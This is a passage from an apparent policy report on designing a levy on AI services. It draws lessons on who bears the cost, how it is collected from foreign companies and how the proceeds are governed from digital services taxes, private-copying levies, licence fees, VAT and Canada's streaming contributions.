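Forecasts also can't replace measurements of who paid a levy. *Amazon Passes France's Digital Services Tax on to Vendors* (Asen and Bunn) cites an advance assessment of the French tax that forecast consumers would bear 55% of it, online vendors 40% and the digital companies 5%. Later studies of Amazon support the small share for the platform but differ on how sellers and consumers divide the rest.

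Langenmayr and Muddasani examined the fees that Amazon charges other companies for storing, packing and delivering their goods, using its published price lists from December 2017 to February 2022 for France, Italy, Spain, the UK and Germany. Germany had no digital services tax, so its fees show what might have happened without one. The researchers compared the change in fees after each tax began with the change over the same period in countries that were not yet taxing, a method called difference-in-differences.

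The paper's June 2025 abstract put the average fee increase at roughly half of the tax, while the 2026 version puts it at roughly the whole tax in most countries. The earlier figure came from an estimate that pooled the countries, in which each percentage point of tax raised fees by 0.5% on average. That estimate gave more weight to the kinds of parcel most common among the products studied. Without those weights, the increase was 1%, which is full pass-through.

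The 2025 paper already included separate estimates for each country, which showed nearly full pass-through in France and Spain. The new abstract matches those results, so it probably describes the typical country instead of the pooled average. The country results are also more useful, because the pooled estimate mixes countries where Amazon behaved differently and partly compares countries that taxed late with countries that were already taxing.

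The researchers then looked at what shoppers paid. The taxes apply to the fees Amazon charges other sellers but not to Amazon's own sales, so they compared the prices of identical products sold by Amazon and by independent sellers using its delivery service, in the year before and the year after each tax began. The table gives their 2025 results, and the last column shows the range consistent with the data.

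| Country | Tax rate | Rise in Amazon's delivery-service fees | Rise in independent sellers' prices, compared with Amazon's own | Extra paid by shoppers per €1 or £1 of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | €1.08–2.27 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | €1.71–2.71 |
| UK | 2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | £1.32–2.73 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, not statistically significant | 0.8% | €0.16–1.07 |

On a typical product in France, priced at about €21.50, the tax came to about 23 cents. The price before VAT rose by 25 to 53 cents, so shoppers paid more than the government collected. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers rounded prices up to end in 49 or 99 cents, or that Amazon also raised other fees, which the two researchers could not observe.

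The size of the British fee increase suggests that the tax was not its only cause. Amazon's fees rose by more than three times the tax rate, and the tax began in April 2020, just as the pandemic was disrupting deliveries. The pandemic may also have changed independent sellers' prices relative to Amazon's, which would distort the comparison used to estimate the tax's effect on shoppers. The estimates would be too low if Amazon raised its own prices after its competitors did, but the researchers checked and found no sign of this.

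Another test uses books, because French and Spanish law limits how far shops can change the price of new ones. If the tax were driving prices up, book prices in those countries should not have risen. In Spain the estimated effect on book prices was close to zero, and in the UK, which has no such law, book prices rose about as much as other prices. In France, however, independent sellers' book prices fell by nearly 4% relative to Amazon's, which the price limits would not explain.

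Amazon absorbed more of the tax in Italy, and the authors think it may have done so to attract sellers. It had less than 17.8% of the Italian market in 2020, compared with 36.2% in Germany. Italy was also the only country where the number of independent sellers rose significantly after the tax began. In Spain, Amazon passed on the tax after six months, when it next published a price list. Prices in the first year of an AI levy might likewise understate what buyers eventually pay.

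These results are a weaker guide to advertising, because Amazon has to store and ship every parcel, while an extra advertisement costs a platform almost nothing. AI services fall somewhere between the two.

Some research on Amazon finds that shoppers bear only part of the charge. *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) used data on individual sellers to study two Amazon fee increases that affected only some products. Sellers passed about 45% of the increase on to consumers and bore the rest. Popularity, market structure and Amazon's algorithms all affected the share passed on.

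The difference from Langenmayr and Muddasani's results may come from who had to pay. When a fee rises for only some products, their sellers find it harder to raise prices because their competitors' costs have not changed. A tax on all marketplace fees raises costs for every independent seller at once. A levy on all AI services would similarly raise costs for every provider, whereas a levy on a few large AI companies would leave their customers with untaxed alternatives.

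Tsai's result also means that the small companies using a platform can end up paying a large part of a charge. Peter Moon, who sells on Amazon in Canada, told The Logic that his company pays enough towards the tax each month to hire another employee. He may be overestimating, but a levy meant to help displaced workers would work against its purpose if it stopped small businesses that use AI from hiring.

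### Households on different incomes

Studies of prices do not show which households paid. Enache argues that digital services taxes tend to be regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer households, because consumers usually bear taxes on particular goods and poorer people spend more of what they earn. She does not measure this, and acknowledges that the effect depends on which services people buy and how much of the tax companies pass on. A levy on AI subscriptions may take a larger share from richer households if they buy most of the subscriptions. But businesses that use AI could pass the levy on through the prices of ordinary goods, which everyone buys.

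The device levies cost households little. CISAC's study gives a range of €1.14 to €3.19 per person a year, which does not match the average of €2 to €5 per family member it gives elsewhere. The calculation appears to assume that buyers pay the whole levy, so households would pay less wherever manufacturers absorb some of it. It also compares households by the devices they own, not by their income.

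A fixed levy can burden poorer buyers more than its average cost suggests, because it adds a larger percentage to the price of cheaper products. A fixed charge of €6 adds 4% to the price of a €150 phone but only 0.5% to that of a €1,200 phone, whereas a 1% levy would add €1.50 to the first and €12 to the second. Similarly, a fixed levy per token would add a larger percentage to the price of a cheap AI model than to that of an expensive one, and people with little money are more likely to choose the cheap model.

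Broadcast licence fees cost households far more. Like Germany's contribution, the UK's £180 fee takes a larger share of income from poorer households, at 1.2% of a £15,000 annual income but 0.2% of a £90,000 one. People who live alone, including many pensioners, also pay more per person, because a household of four adults pays the same fee.

Exemptions help some of the poorest households. The UK gives free licences to people aged 75 or over who receive Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, and halves the fee for people who are blind. Germany exempts people who receive its main means-tested benefits and reduces the contribution for some disabled people. The income-based exemptions rely on existing benefit tests, so broadcasters don't have to assess anyone's finances. But many pensioners who qualify for Pension Credit never claim it, and so miss the free licence too. Low-paid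 workers who receive none of these benefits pay the same amount as wealthy people.

Evasion also raises the cost for people who pay. The device levies mostly avoid this because the manufacturer or importer pays, but a licence fee depends on millions of households paying. UK evasion was about 12%, and if everyone had paid, the BBC could have raised the same amount from a fee about £20 lower.

Some UK households don't pay the £180 television licence fee because they can't afford it. Watching live television without a licence is a criminal offence with a fine of up to £1,000, which these households will also struggle to pay. An AI levy collected from companies would spare households the bills and the fines, even if they paid for it through higher prices.

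## Collecting from companies in other countries

The largest AI companies are American, so in most countries a levy on AI services would be legally owed mainly by foreign companies. These companies can sell a subscription to someone in Lisbon or Jakarta without an office there. To collect the levy, a government has to find out who is selling, determine which customers are in its territory and make the seller pay.

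Two long-standing rules limit what a country can collect from foreign companies. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a sufficient physical presence there, a principle that Hebous and colleagues trace to 1928. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries also traditionally refuse to enforce another country's tax claims, so the French tax office cannot collect an unpaid bill through a California court. Governments have therefore put charges on sales instead of profits. To collect these charges, they rely on the seller's wish to keep its local customers, or they collect from someone in their own country.

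### Mail-order sales and cloud storage

Private-copying levies faced this problem early, because shoppers could order blank discs from abroad. Opus Supplies, a German company, sold blank media to Dutch customers through Dutch-language websites. Its contracts had a carrier deliver the goods in the customer's name, which made the customer formally the importer. Dutch law charged the levy to the manufacturer or importer, and Opus paid no levy in Germany or the Netherlands. To collect the levy, the Dutch collecting society would have had to pursue each buyer for a few euros.

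In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country that permits private copying must make sure authors actually receive compensation, even if the seller is in another member state. If collecting from buyers is impossible in practice, national courts have to interpret their law so that the commercial seller pays.

Austro-Mechana, the Austrian collecting society, claimed about €1.9 million from Amazon for recording media sold to Austrian customers in the first half of 2004. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that a seller cannot refuse to pay the levy in the customer's country because it has already paid a similar one elsewhere. The seller has to seek a refund in the other country, so it risks paying twice.

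A later case between Austro-Mechana and Amazon concerned where Austro-Mechana could sue. Amazon's European sales company is in Luxembourg, and the lower Austrian courts thought they had no jurisdiction. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that failing to pay the levy counts as a wrong that harms the collecting society, which can therefore sue where the harm occurs. A judgment from Vienna can then be enforced in Luxembourg. Tax offices have a similar advantage within the EU, because member states must help collect each other's taxes.

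Cloud storage involves no delivery and no importer. Strato, a German company, rents online storage to Austrian customers, and Austro-Mechana wanted a levy on that too. Strato argued that its server prices already included a German levy and that its customers had paid the Austrian one on their own phones and computers. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in this case that countries may exempt the cloud provider as long as authors still receive adequate compensation. A country can therefore collect from phone importers, who are already in the levy system.

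These rulings all rest on a directive that obliges member states to compensate authors. No such directive exists for displaced workers, so a court would have no comparable reason to interpret national law broadly enough to cover a foreign AI company.

### Streaming services with a base elsewhere in the EU

EU media law normally makes each service subject to the rules of the country where it is based, even when it serves viewers elsewhere in the EU. For Netflix, that country is the Netherlands. Article 13(2) of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive makes an exception for financial contributions. A member state that requires its own services to help pay for European works may require the same of services based in other member states that target its audience. The contribution must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, so Denmark could not charge Netflix and exempt a similar Danish service.

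The directive's preamble lists signs that a service is targeting a country, such as the service's main language and advertising or programmes aimed at people there. Under Article 13(3), the targeted country can base the contribution only on revenue earned there. If the home country also charges the service, it must take the other countries' charges into account. Services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt. The directive's home-country rule does not protect services from outside the EU, which each member state can regulate under its own law.

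AI services have no equivalent of Article 13(2), and EU law on online services also generally leaves regulation to a company's home country. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not make online platforms from other member states register with its communications regulator, send it information and pay it a contribution. The law on online services does not apply to taxation, so France could probably tax an AI company based in Ireland on its French sales. A requirement to spend money on retraining would be much easier to challenge unless the EU first passed a rule permitting it.

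Even where a country clearly has the power to charge, companies can dispute the amount. Geist, a Canadian law professor who criticises such rules, reports in his commentary *The Online Streaming Act Bill Comes Due* that Netflix has gone to Belgium's constitutional court over a proposed rise in contributions towards 9.5% by 2027. He says most European requirements are between 0.5% and about 6%, with France far higher.

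### Value-added tax on imported services

Value-added tax (VAT) already solves most of the practical problems. VAT is a tax on consumption, so the country where the customer lives has the claim to it. Older laws often treated a service as taking place where the seller performed it, so a film streamed from abroad escaped the tax. Hebous and colleagues explain that a country needs a rule that treats the sale as taking place where the customer is, and then a way to collect the tax.

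For sales to consumers, the foreign seller usually has to register with the tax authority in the customer's country, add the local VAT and pay it over. More than 60 countries use this method for online services and cheap imported goods. The method needs a simple procedure, because a company that sells in dozens of countries will otherwise have to register in each one. A seller from outside the EU can register in one member state and file a single return for its consumer sales in all 27.

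Under EU rules, sellers generally need two matching pieces of evidence of a customer's location, such as a billing address and the country of the bank card. Someone in Lyon who uses a VPN to appear to be in Oregon usually still has a French card and a French address. The method can place a few customers in the wrong country, but it is good enough for a tax on millions of them.

Countries can also make a platform collect the tax. Under EU law, an app store or similar marketplace generally counts as the seller of the online services it sells for others, so it owes the VAT on the whole price. This lets a tax office deal with one large company instead of thousands of small sellers, many of them abroad. The company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site where performers sell videos and photographs, contested the rule after the British tax authority assessed it on everything that fans paid, arguing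 that it owed VAT only on the 20% it kept. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule in 2023.

A foreign seller might still ignore the law, though American experience suggests that large companies mostly comply. In 2018 the US Supreme Court allowed states to collect sales tax from sellers with no physical presence there. The immediate gain in revenue was modest, partly because many large online sellers were already collecting the tax. To reach sellers that don't comply, Argentina has card issuers add the tax to residents' payments to foreign digital services, so the state doesn't need the seller's cooperation.

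When the customer is a business, it calculates the VAT on the imported service and reports it on its own return, a system called the "reverse charge". A shop that pays €10,000 for foreign software at a 20% rate reports €2,000 of VAT and, if all its own sales are taxable, deducts the same €2,000, so it has no reason to hide the purchase. Banks, schools and public bodies often cannot deduct the VAT, so they owe the money, and Hebous and colleagues say they need particular attention. If businesses could not deduct an AI levy, every business buyer would owe it and have a reason to hide its purchases.

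The International Monetary Fund paper argues for VAT over digital services taxes, partly because of the revenue. It estimates that a fully effective VAT on domestic and imported digital services could raise up to about 12% of all tax revenue in advanced economies, 7.7% in low-income countries and 3.4% in emerging economies. These upper limits assume that companies deliver every suitable service digitally, and much of the money would come from domestic sellers. They are a poor guide to what a levy on AI alone would raise.

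The paper also finds that countries import fewer digital services after adopting a digital services tax. It takes this as a sign that local customers bear the tax through higher prices, which fits the evidence from Amazon's fees. VAT is meant to fall on customers, whereas many supporters of an AI levy want AI companies to pay out of their profits. A government can still use VAT's collection methods for a separate levy, as France does when streaming services declare its film levy with their VAT return.

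### Trade pressure and the Canadian dispute

VAT applies to local and foreign sellers alike, but a charge on one industry can look like it targets the country that dominates that industry. Canada has tried two such charges on online companies and withdrawn both under American pressure.

The first was a digital services tax of 3% on large platforms' revenue from Canadian users. It would have applied to companies such as Google, Meta and Uber, and the money would have gone into the general budget. President Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025, and the Canadian government cancelled it two days later, the day before the first payments were due.

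The second charge, for culture, came under the Online Streaming Act of 2023, which extended Canada's broadcasting law to internet services. In 2024 the broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), ordered services with at least C$25 million in annual Canadian revenue to pay 5% of that revenue into funds for Canadian and Indigenous content, including local news. It identified the payers from a confidential annual survey and did not publish their names.

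Amazon, Apple, Spotify and a group that included Netflix went to court. Spotify said it had never needed to work out its revenue by territory and might not finish in time for the first payment. This is a little surprising because Canada has required foreign digital services to collect its sales tax since 2021, though the CRTC may define revenue differently from the tax authority.

In December 2024, Judge Webb of the Federal Court of Appeal suspended all the payments for Amazon, Apple and Spotify (Webb, 2024). He suspended only the local news fund payments for members of the Netflix group, because the group had asked only about those. He reasoned that the companies would probably never get their money back if they won. Amazon and Apple had asked the funds to promise refunds, mostly without success. The government objected that the companies had not said how much they would owe or how it would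 affect them. Webb answered that each would owe at least C$1.25 million a year, which he considered enough.

Companies could make the same argument against any AI levy they paid directly into a workers' fund. They would find it harder to have payments to a tax authority suspended, because the authority can refund a company that wins its case, even after the government has spent the money on displaced workers.

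The court heard the main case in June 2025. The companies questioned the regulator's authority, its treatment of foreign-owned services and its power to direct their money to local news. The suspension was still in force in February 2026, according to a law firm's review, Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026). The streaming companies also tried to challenge a separate requirement to disclose financial information. Lethbridge News Now's *Big streamers’ challenge of CRTC financial disclosure rules won’t go ahead* (2026) reported that in March the court refused to hear that case because it was premature.

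In May 2026 the CRTC raised the total to 15% by adding a 10% investment obligation. A service with C$100 million in Canadian revenue would pay C$5 million to the funds and invest C$10 million in Canadian programmes. At least 30% of the C$10 million had to go to productions in which a Canadian held most of the copyright, and any shortfall went to the Canada Media Fund, which supports Canadian television and digital media.

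The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios and streaming services, called the new obligations discriminatory and a breach of CUSMA, Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. One complaint is that the services pay into funds from which they do not benefit. Geist adds that the same decision reduced what Canadian broadcasters had to contribute, so foreign companies were in effect paying for their competitors' cut. Much of what the services already spend in Canada would not have counted toward the new obligations, because they keep the copyright. The association's Canadian branch says global studios and streaming services spend C$5.3 billion a year making films and series in the country.

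Canadian ministers have argued that streaming services should pay their fair share, as companies do in other countries. The revenue threshold does not depend on nationality. Cable and satellite companies in Canada already contribute, and their payments are shrinking, so exempting streaming services would leave them paying for a system that their foreign competitors do not have to support. CUSMA also exempts cultural industries from most of its rules, although it lets the other member countries retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect.

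The stronger American complaint seems to be the one about the funds, since companies that pay equally are not treated equally if only some of them can apply for the money. A fund for displaced workers would avoid this complaint, because no AI company, foreign or domestic, would receive anything. But the fund could not use the cultural exemption, and a revenue threshold that happened to exempt local AI companies would draw the same accusation that Canada faced.

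Within weeks, on 3 June, the culture minister, Marc Miller, said the government would direct the CRTC to back down and would give the sector C$600 million of public money instead. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers’ financial contributions* that the Motion Picture Association had asked the cabinet to reconsider and that the US ambassador had called for the policy to be rescinded. When asked whether this was another concession to Washington, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was looking at how much the policy would cost Canadians.

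It was unclear at first whether the original 5% would survive. After a judge asked for an explanation, the government told the court on 17 July that it intended to eliminate that too. Geist (2026), in *Starting Over*, thought the court would now probably treat the case as moot, with nothing left to decide, which would leave open whether Canada had the power to impose the 5% in the first place. Miller still insisted that the eventual contribution "won't be zero".

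The concession seems to have gained Canada little. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Canada would not "really get credit" for it (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ CanCon payments, provide government funding instead*). On 21 August Carney suspended the trade talks, blaming last-minute changes in the American terms. His *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Canada-U.S. trade negotiations* (2026) said the immediate result was a 50% US tariff on about $28 billion of Canadian goods, which Canada promised to match.

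Accounts differ on how much streaming contributed to the collapse, and the statement does not mention it. *Carney outlines last-minute issues with US-Canada trade negotiations* (Parks, 2026) listed Carney's objections the next day as American demands to keep some car tariffs, limit Canada's right to sign trade deals with other countries and restrict its language protections. Those protections included rules that make streaming services show Canadian and French-language programmes prominently. Greer maintained that the American concern was the financial contributions. *Culture Off the Table?* (Geist, 2026) concluded that digital policy overall had not been a major obstacle, since the two sides had apparently agreed on most of it. *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the CRTC said it would go ahead with the visibility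 rules anyway.

Meanwhile the 5% charge remained in force, but the payments stopped. The accounting firm that handles them told the funds that no new transfers would arrive by the 31 August deadline, according to *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act* (Legree, 2026). Webb's order had excused the Netflix group only from the local news payment, so unless a later order went further, some of the missing money was still due. Few companies would hurry to pay a charge that the government had promised to abolish. In September the government told the court that its plans had not changed, even though the talks that might have justified them had failed (Legree, 2026, *‘Nothing further to report’*).

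The November budget provided the C$600 million, but only for the year ending in March 2027. Geist (2026), in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*, calculated that the public would pay more than double what the services would have owed under the 5% rule, with the money going to largely the same recipients. The government had still not given the CRTC the new instructions it had promised in June.

Miller said that month that streaming services would eventually have to pay, but *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports that he would not give a date. He suggested that the government might require them to invest directly in Canadian programmes instead of paying into independent funds. The next day Carney said it wasn't necessary to tax big technology companies. His office would not say whether he meant the streaming contributions, according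 to *Federal government won't clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

Canada is unusually exposed to American trade pressure because it sends most of its exports to the United States. The UK and France have kept their digital services taxes despite American threats. Even so, a trade dispute could interrupt the income from a levy on American AI companies, so a country that used the levy to pay its displaced workers would need a way to keep paying them.

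One alternative is a customs duty on AI services. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1998 not to charge duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films, and Hebous and colleagues report that this agreement lapsed at the end of March 2026. No country has introduced such a duty. Many trade agreements still forbid them, and several recent agreements with the United States commit the other country to support a permanent ban. The estimated revenue is at most about a third of 1% of government income. A duty would also apply only to foreign sellers, so it is more open to claims of discrimination than a levy on all sellers.

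### Which uses of AI a levy could reach

Suppose a government wants to charge 3% on AI use in its territory. The table shows how existing collection methods would apply to a foreign chatbot subscription, a business that buys AI through a cloud company, and a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

| Collection method | Foreign chatbot subscription | AI through a cloud reseller | Downloaded model on own machines |
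|---|---|---|---|
| Seller registers and pays | Yes | Yes, if the AI has its own price | No, there is no sale |
| Platform or reseller pays for the developer | Yes, for purchases in an app store | Yes | No |
| Buyer reports and pays | Impractical for households | Yes | Only if the firm has to report its own use |
| Charge on chips or servers | Only if they are in the country | Only if they are in the country | Yes, whatever the machines do |

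A levy on chatbot subscriptions would be easy to collect, because the companies that sell them online already have to charge VAT on them in the EU and many other countries. The seller knows the customer's card and billing address, and a levy could use the same records and much of the same VAT return. Collection would be easier still for subscriptions bought through a phone's app store, since the store takes the payment. If a company refused to register, the government could follow Argentina and collect through card issuers. Small foreign companies are the most likely to be missed, because they have less to lose by ignoring a distant tax office.

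Businesses often buy AI from a cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon, instead of from the company that developed it. The levy is convenient to collect from the cloud company, because that company bills the customers, measures how many tokens they use and often has a local subsidiary. The developer may not know who the final customers are.

It is hard to tell how much of a bill is for AI. If a French insurer pays a cloud company €1 million a year and €300,000 of it is for AI models, a 3% levy comes to €9,000. If the cloud company sells everything as a package and attributes only €100,000 to AI, the levy falls to €3,000. An accounting program with a built-in AI assistant may have no separate price for the assistant. A fixed charge per token would avoid arguments over prices, but the tax office would depend on token counts that only the sellers hold.

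A multinational could also avoid the levy by buying AI access through its Irish subsidiary and letting its French staff use it. VAT has the same weakness, and Hebous and colleagues recommend rules for services that cross a border inside a single company. The reverse charge would help because French authorities can audit the French business even if they can't audit the seller. Since the levy would cost the business money, it would have a reason to underreport its purchases. Auditors would need to check its return against other records, such as cloud companies' reports of their sales to French customers.

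VAT-style collection doesn't work when a firm downloads a model and runs it itself. Developers publish the weights of some capable models (the numbers that determine how a model answers), and anyone with suitable computers can use them. The developer may charge nothing and not know who uses the model. There is then no sale or token bill to tax and no foreign seller to collect from. Representative Greg Casar's AI levy bill in the US Congress has a clause on such models. A levy could still reach a company that runs one for paying customers, because that company is an ordinary seller.

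A government could require firms to count and report the tokens they generate for their own use. Some countries tax the electricity that factories produce for themselves, which an inspector can check by reading a meter on the generator. Tokens are harder to check because the firm controls the software that would count them and could run some of the work on an undeclared machine. Large companies with auditors and cautious lawyers would probably report honestly, but a small office with a few powerful computers would be almost impossible to check.

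The government could instead put the levy on equipment, as countries do with private-copying levies. AI chips have few importers, and the government could collect the levy before the chips reached their users. But the levy would also fall on chips used for other computing, such as weather forecasting or film animation, and a firm could avoid it by renting chips in a foreign data centre. The reverse charge could cover the rental, but it would not distinguish AI from other computing either. The government would also charge twice for some AI, once on a cloud company's local chips and again on its sales, unless it credited one payment against the other.

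This gap matters more at higher levy rates. Suppose a business pays €1 million a year for AI through a cloud company, and could do the same work on its own machines for €1.1 million, including the staff to run them. If the seller adds a 3% levy to the price, the bill rises to €1.03 million and the business has no reason to switch. Once the levy passes 10%, running its own model is cheaper.

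## Who sets the rate and who receives the money

Every levy needs rules on how high it is, who owes it, who can claim the proceeds and how to divide them. Established firms or groups can capture each of these decisions, steering the rules or the proceeds to their own benefit. This can happen without corruption, because governments consult the people who understand a levy best, and sometimes give them a vote on the decisions, and those people are usually the ones who pay the levy or depend on its proceeds.

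A high rate doesn't prove capture, since a government may simply want artists to have more money. Suspicion is more justified when the people who gain from a decision also make it, using evidence they supplied, and someone who had no say pays for it.

### France's private-copying commission

In France a commission, not parliament, decides which devices carry the private-copying levy and how much is due on each. According to its report on 2021 to 2023, the Commission copie privée has 12 members representing rightsholders, six representing consumers and six representing manufacturers and importers. The state appoints the chair from its senior judges and auditors, and the chair's vote breaks ties.

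With half the seats, the rightsholders can block any proposal, and they need only the chair or one other member to pass their own. The manufacturers need the support of every consumer member even to force a tie. Walking out would not help them much either. A vote normally requires three quarters of the members to be present, but if too few attend, the chair can call a second meeting that decides with whoever is there.

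Inspectors from the finance and culture ministries reviewed the system in 2022. *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée* (Alaoui, Maréchal et al., 2022) reports that the government could not find six consumer associations willing to join that year. Three accepted, all with trade union roots, and took two seats each. Three ministries also send representatives, who can speak but not vote, and the industry representative stopped attending in 2019.

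To set a tariff, the commission first surveys people about the files they have copied in the past six months, excluding copies from unlawful sources. It then estimates what rightsholders would have earned if people had bought lawful equivalents, and cuts that amount by 85%. The members then negotiate a further reduction, which averages 55%. For example, if lawful purchases for a typical phone would have earned rightsholders €200, the first cut would leave €30 and an average negotiated reduction would leave €13.50. The most common levy on a new phone is €14, about 3% of the average price.

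Alaoui and colleagues found weaknesses in most of these steps. The surveys covered 600 people on average, compared with more than 7,000 in Italy and almost 16,000 in Germany's latest round, and about a fifth of the answers were unusable. People also tend to under-report illegal copying, which inflates the lawful total. The commission valued a copied film using the 2010 prices of a DVD, a Blu-ray disc and four cinema tickets, and ignored video on demand. Even the 85% cut was negotiated, in 2001. The inspectors concluded that the final round of bargaining affects the tariff more than the calculation before it.

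The manufacturers' association AFNUM complained in *Rémunération pour Copie Privée* (2023) that the commission's structure favoured rightsholders, who could still block proposals despite the chair's efforts to balance the debate. AFNUM's members pay the levy and so have an interest in lowering it, but the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir (2014) had also objected to tariffs well above those in the rest of Europe. The inspectors found that France collected twice the European average per head. They attributed the high tariffs to a tradition of supporting the arts, a political choice that voters may share.

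Although rightsholders have an advantage in this bargaining, manufacturers have also won some large reductions. USB sticks once carried levies of 20% to 45% of their average price, and in 2019 the levy on the largest sticks fell from €52.10 to €4.60.

Rightsholders have also supplied some of the evidence. The inspectors described a 2018 survey of what people would be willing to pay for private copies as the commission's own. When a member questioned a similar description in March 2026, another member explained that the rightsholders had run the survey and that the commission had not endorsed it, according to the minutes of the Commission copie privée (2026).

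Newer businesses had no vote. In 2021 the commission set a separate levy on refurbished phones and tablets, which compete mainly by being cheaper than new ones. The refurbishers' trade association had no seat among the manufacturers, so it could only present its case at a hearing. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decision in 2022 because of a procedural error, and the commission adopted a replacement in January 2023.

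The inspectors suggested adding two voting vice-chairs chosen for their knowledge of economics and statistics. They also considered giving rightsholders and manufacturers equal numbers of seats and removing consumer representatives, which would be odd because buyers may well be paying the levy. Their third option was to have an independent regulator set the rate, but they expected rightsholders to distrust it.

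The commission has kept its membership and worked on better surveys instead. According to minutes from the Commission copie privée (2025), the Conseil d'État has since hinted that the current tariffs are becoming obsolete because they no longer match how people use their devices. In 2026 an expert compared the rightsholders' and manufacturers' positions on how to value a copy, but he had not yet spoken to the consumer members (Commission copie privée (2026), minutes of a later meeting).

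### How the money is divided

French law fixes the split between groups of recipients. Authors get half of the music money, while performers and producers get a quarter each. The three groups share film money equally, and authors and publishers split the money for text and images in half. These shares have not changed since 1985, and they protect the weaker parties. Performers get as much of the music levy as producers do, whereas a 2022 industry agreement on streaming guarantees them a minimum of only 11% or 13% of what the producer receives from the platform.

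Copie France, the society that collects the levy, passes the money to other societies, sometimes through an intermediary. According to Alaoui and colleagues, SACEM, the largest music society, receives its share through a body that plays no part in dividing it. Each stage takes time and can add a fee. Societies that publish their costs for the levy generally deduct between 6% and 15%, but some do not report these costs separately.

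A society must also spend 25% of what it receives on cultural projects. Fees of 6% to 15% on the remainder leave about €64 to €70 of every €100 for individuals.

About 200,000 authors and performers received money in 2020, and half of them got less than €80. The inspectors put the average at €600, although their figures for the eight main societies work out at about €410. At SACEM, half the recipients got €20 or less. The top 1%, roughly 350 people, averaged €26,107 and together received more than half of what SACEM paid to creators. Kretschmer calculated that recording artists receive less than one cent per album from device levies in Europe.

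People presumably copy popular songs more often than obscure ones, so this concentration is not necessarily a sign of capture. For most recipients, the levy also makes up more than 40% of what the societies pay them, though that total is usually very small. But a levy divided by popularity mostly pays successful artists, even when it is justified by the needs of struggling ones.

The societies have more discretion over the money for cultural projects. France's 25% share is near the upper end of the 0% to 33% range that Kretschmer found across Europe. French societies spend about €75 million of levy money a year this way and, with money from other sources, make more than 10,000 grants. They choose their own criteria, and their members vote on the committees' recommendations. Three societies together gave music festivals €12.3 million in 2019, close to the €13.7 million the state gave in 2017.

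Some of this grant money might be used to defend the levy itself. The inspectors asked the government to clarify whether the money could go to organisations that defend the professions, including unions. A report by the Assemblée nationale found that the societies had made real but insufficient efforts to be open about this spending.

Societies can also gain from money that they do not pay out. French radio stations, television channels and venues pay for the recorded music they play, and part of that money was due to performers, most of them American, from countries that had no reciprocal agreement with France. The societies treated these sums as impossible to distribute and spent them on French cultural projects, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that foreign performers were entitled to payment. This money came from a different charge than the device levy but went into the same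 cultural budget.

A worse failure occurred in Spain, where police investigated members of SGAE, the country's main society for authors and music publishers, over royalties from music that television channels broadcast in the middle of the night to almost nobody. CISAC expelled SGAE for a year in 2019 over its governance and the fairness of its payments. The royalties came from broadcasting, but the same kind of organisation also divides device levies.

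The Commission de contrôle des organismes de gestion des droits d'auteur et des droits voisins, which has close links to the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, monitors the French societies. One of the audit office's chamber presidents has chaired it since April 2025, according to its *Les obligations de transparence et d'information des organismes de gestion collective* (2025). Alaoui and colleagues report that the commission has repeatedly criticised the stacking of fees and has recommended limiting a society's total management costs to 15%. France abolished one intermediary society in 2019, and the inspectors thought that others could also be abolished.

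### Canada's rules for broadcasters and streaming services

In Canada, recipients of the money do not vote on the rate. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, sets it after a public hearing. For its May 2026 rules, it received 480 written submissions and heard 78 parties over three weeks. The rules are a good test of whether a regulator without seats for interested parties avoids capture, but only on paper, because the government, under American trade pressure, told the CRTC to change course before they could take effect.

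Most parties proposed terms that favoured themselves. The producers' association wanted large broadcasters to spend 30% of their revenue on Canadian programmes. Corus, a broadcaster, proposed a 20% rate for both Canadian companies and streaming services. Rogers, which owns sports channels, wanted a 5% rate for everyone and no charge on sports revenue. Quebecor, another Canadian media group, asked for lighter overall obligations and for streaming services to pay at least 20% into independent production funds. Netflix, Apple and Roku wanted their own rate to be 5% or less.

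The CRTC (2026) set rates of 25% for Canadian broadcasters and 15% for streaming services, including the 5% it ordered in 2024. The table applies the old and new rates to invented companies with C$200 million each in Canadian revenue.

| Company | Required spending before | Required spending under the May 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Large Canadian group on the lowest rate for such groups (30%) | C$60 million | C$50 million |
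| Large Canadian group on the highest rate (45%) | C$90 million | C$50 million |
| Independent Canadian broadcaster on a 20% rate | C$40 million | C$50 million |
| Streaming service | C$10 million | C$30 million |

The reductions were for the groups with the highest existing requirements, which the CRTC identifies as Bell, Rogers and Quebecor. Independent broadcasters generally had rates of 20% to 30%, so some of the larger ones might have had to spend more. Broadcasters with less than C$25 million in revenue would have owed nothing.

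The rules also required large streaming services to spend 30% of the full 15%, not only of the new 10%, on productions with majority Canadian copyright. The streaming service in the table would therefore have spent at least C$9 million this way. The copyright could belong to a broadcaster or an independent producer, so the service could have met the condition by making a series with Bell, one of its competitors. The large Canadian groups also had to spend 30%, but only with independent producers.

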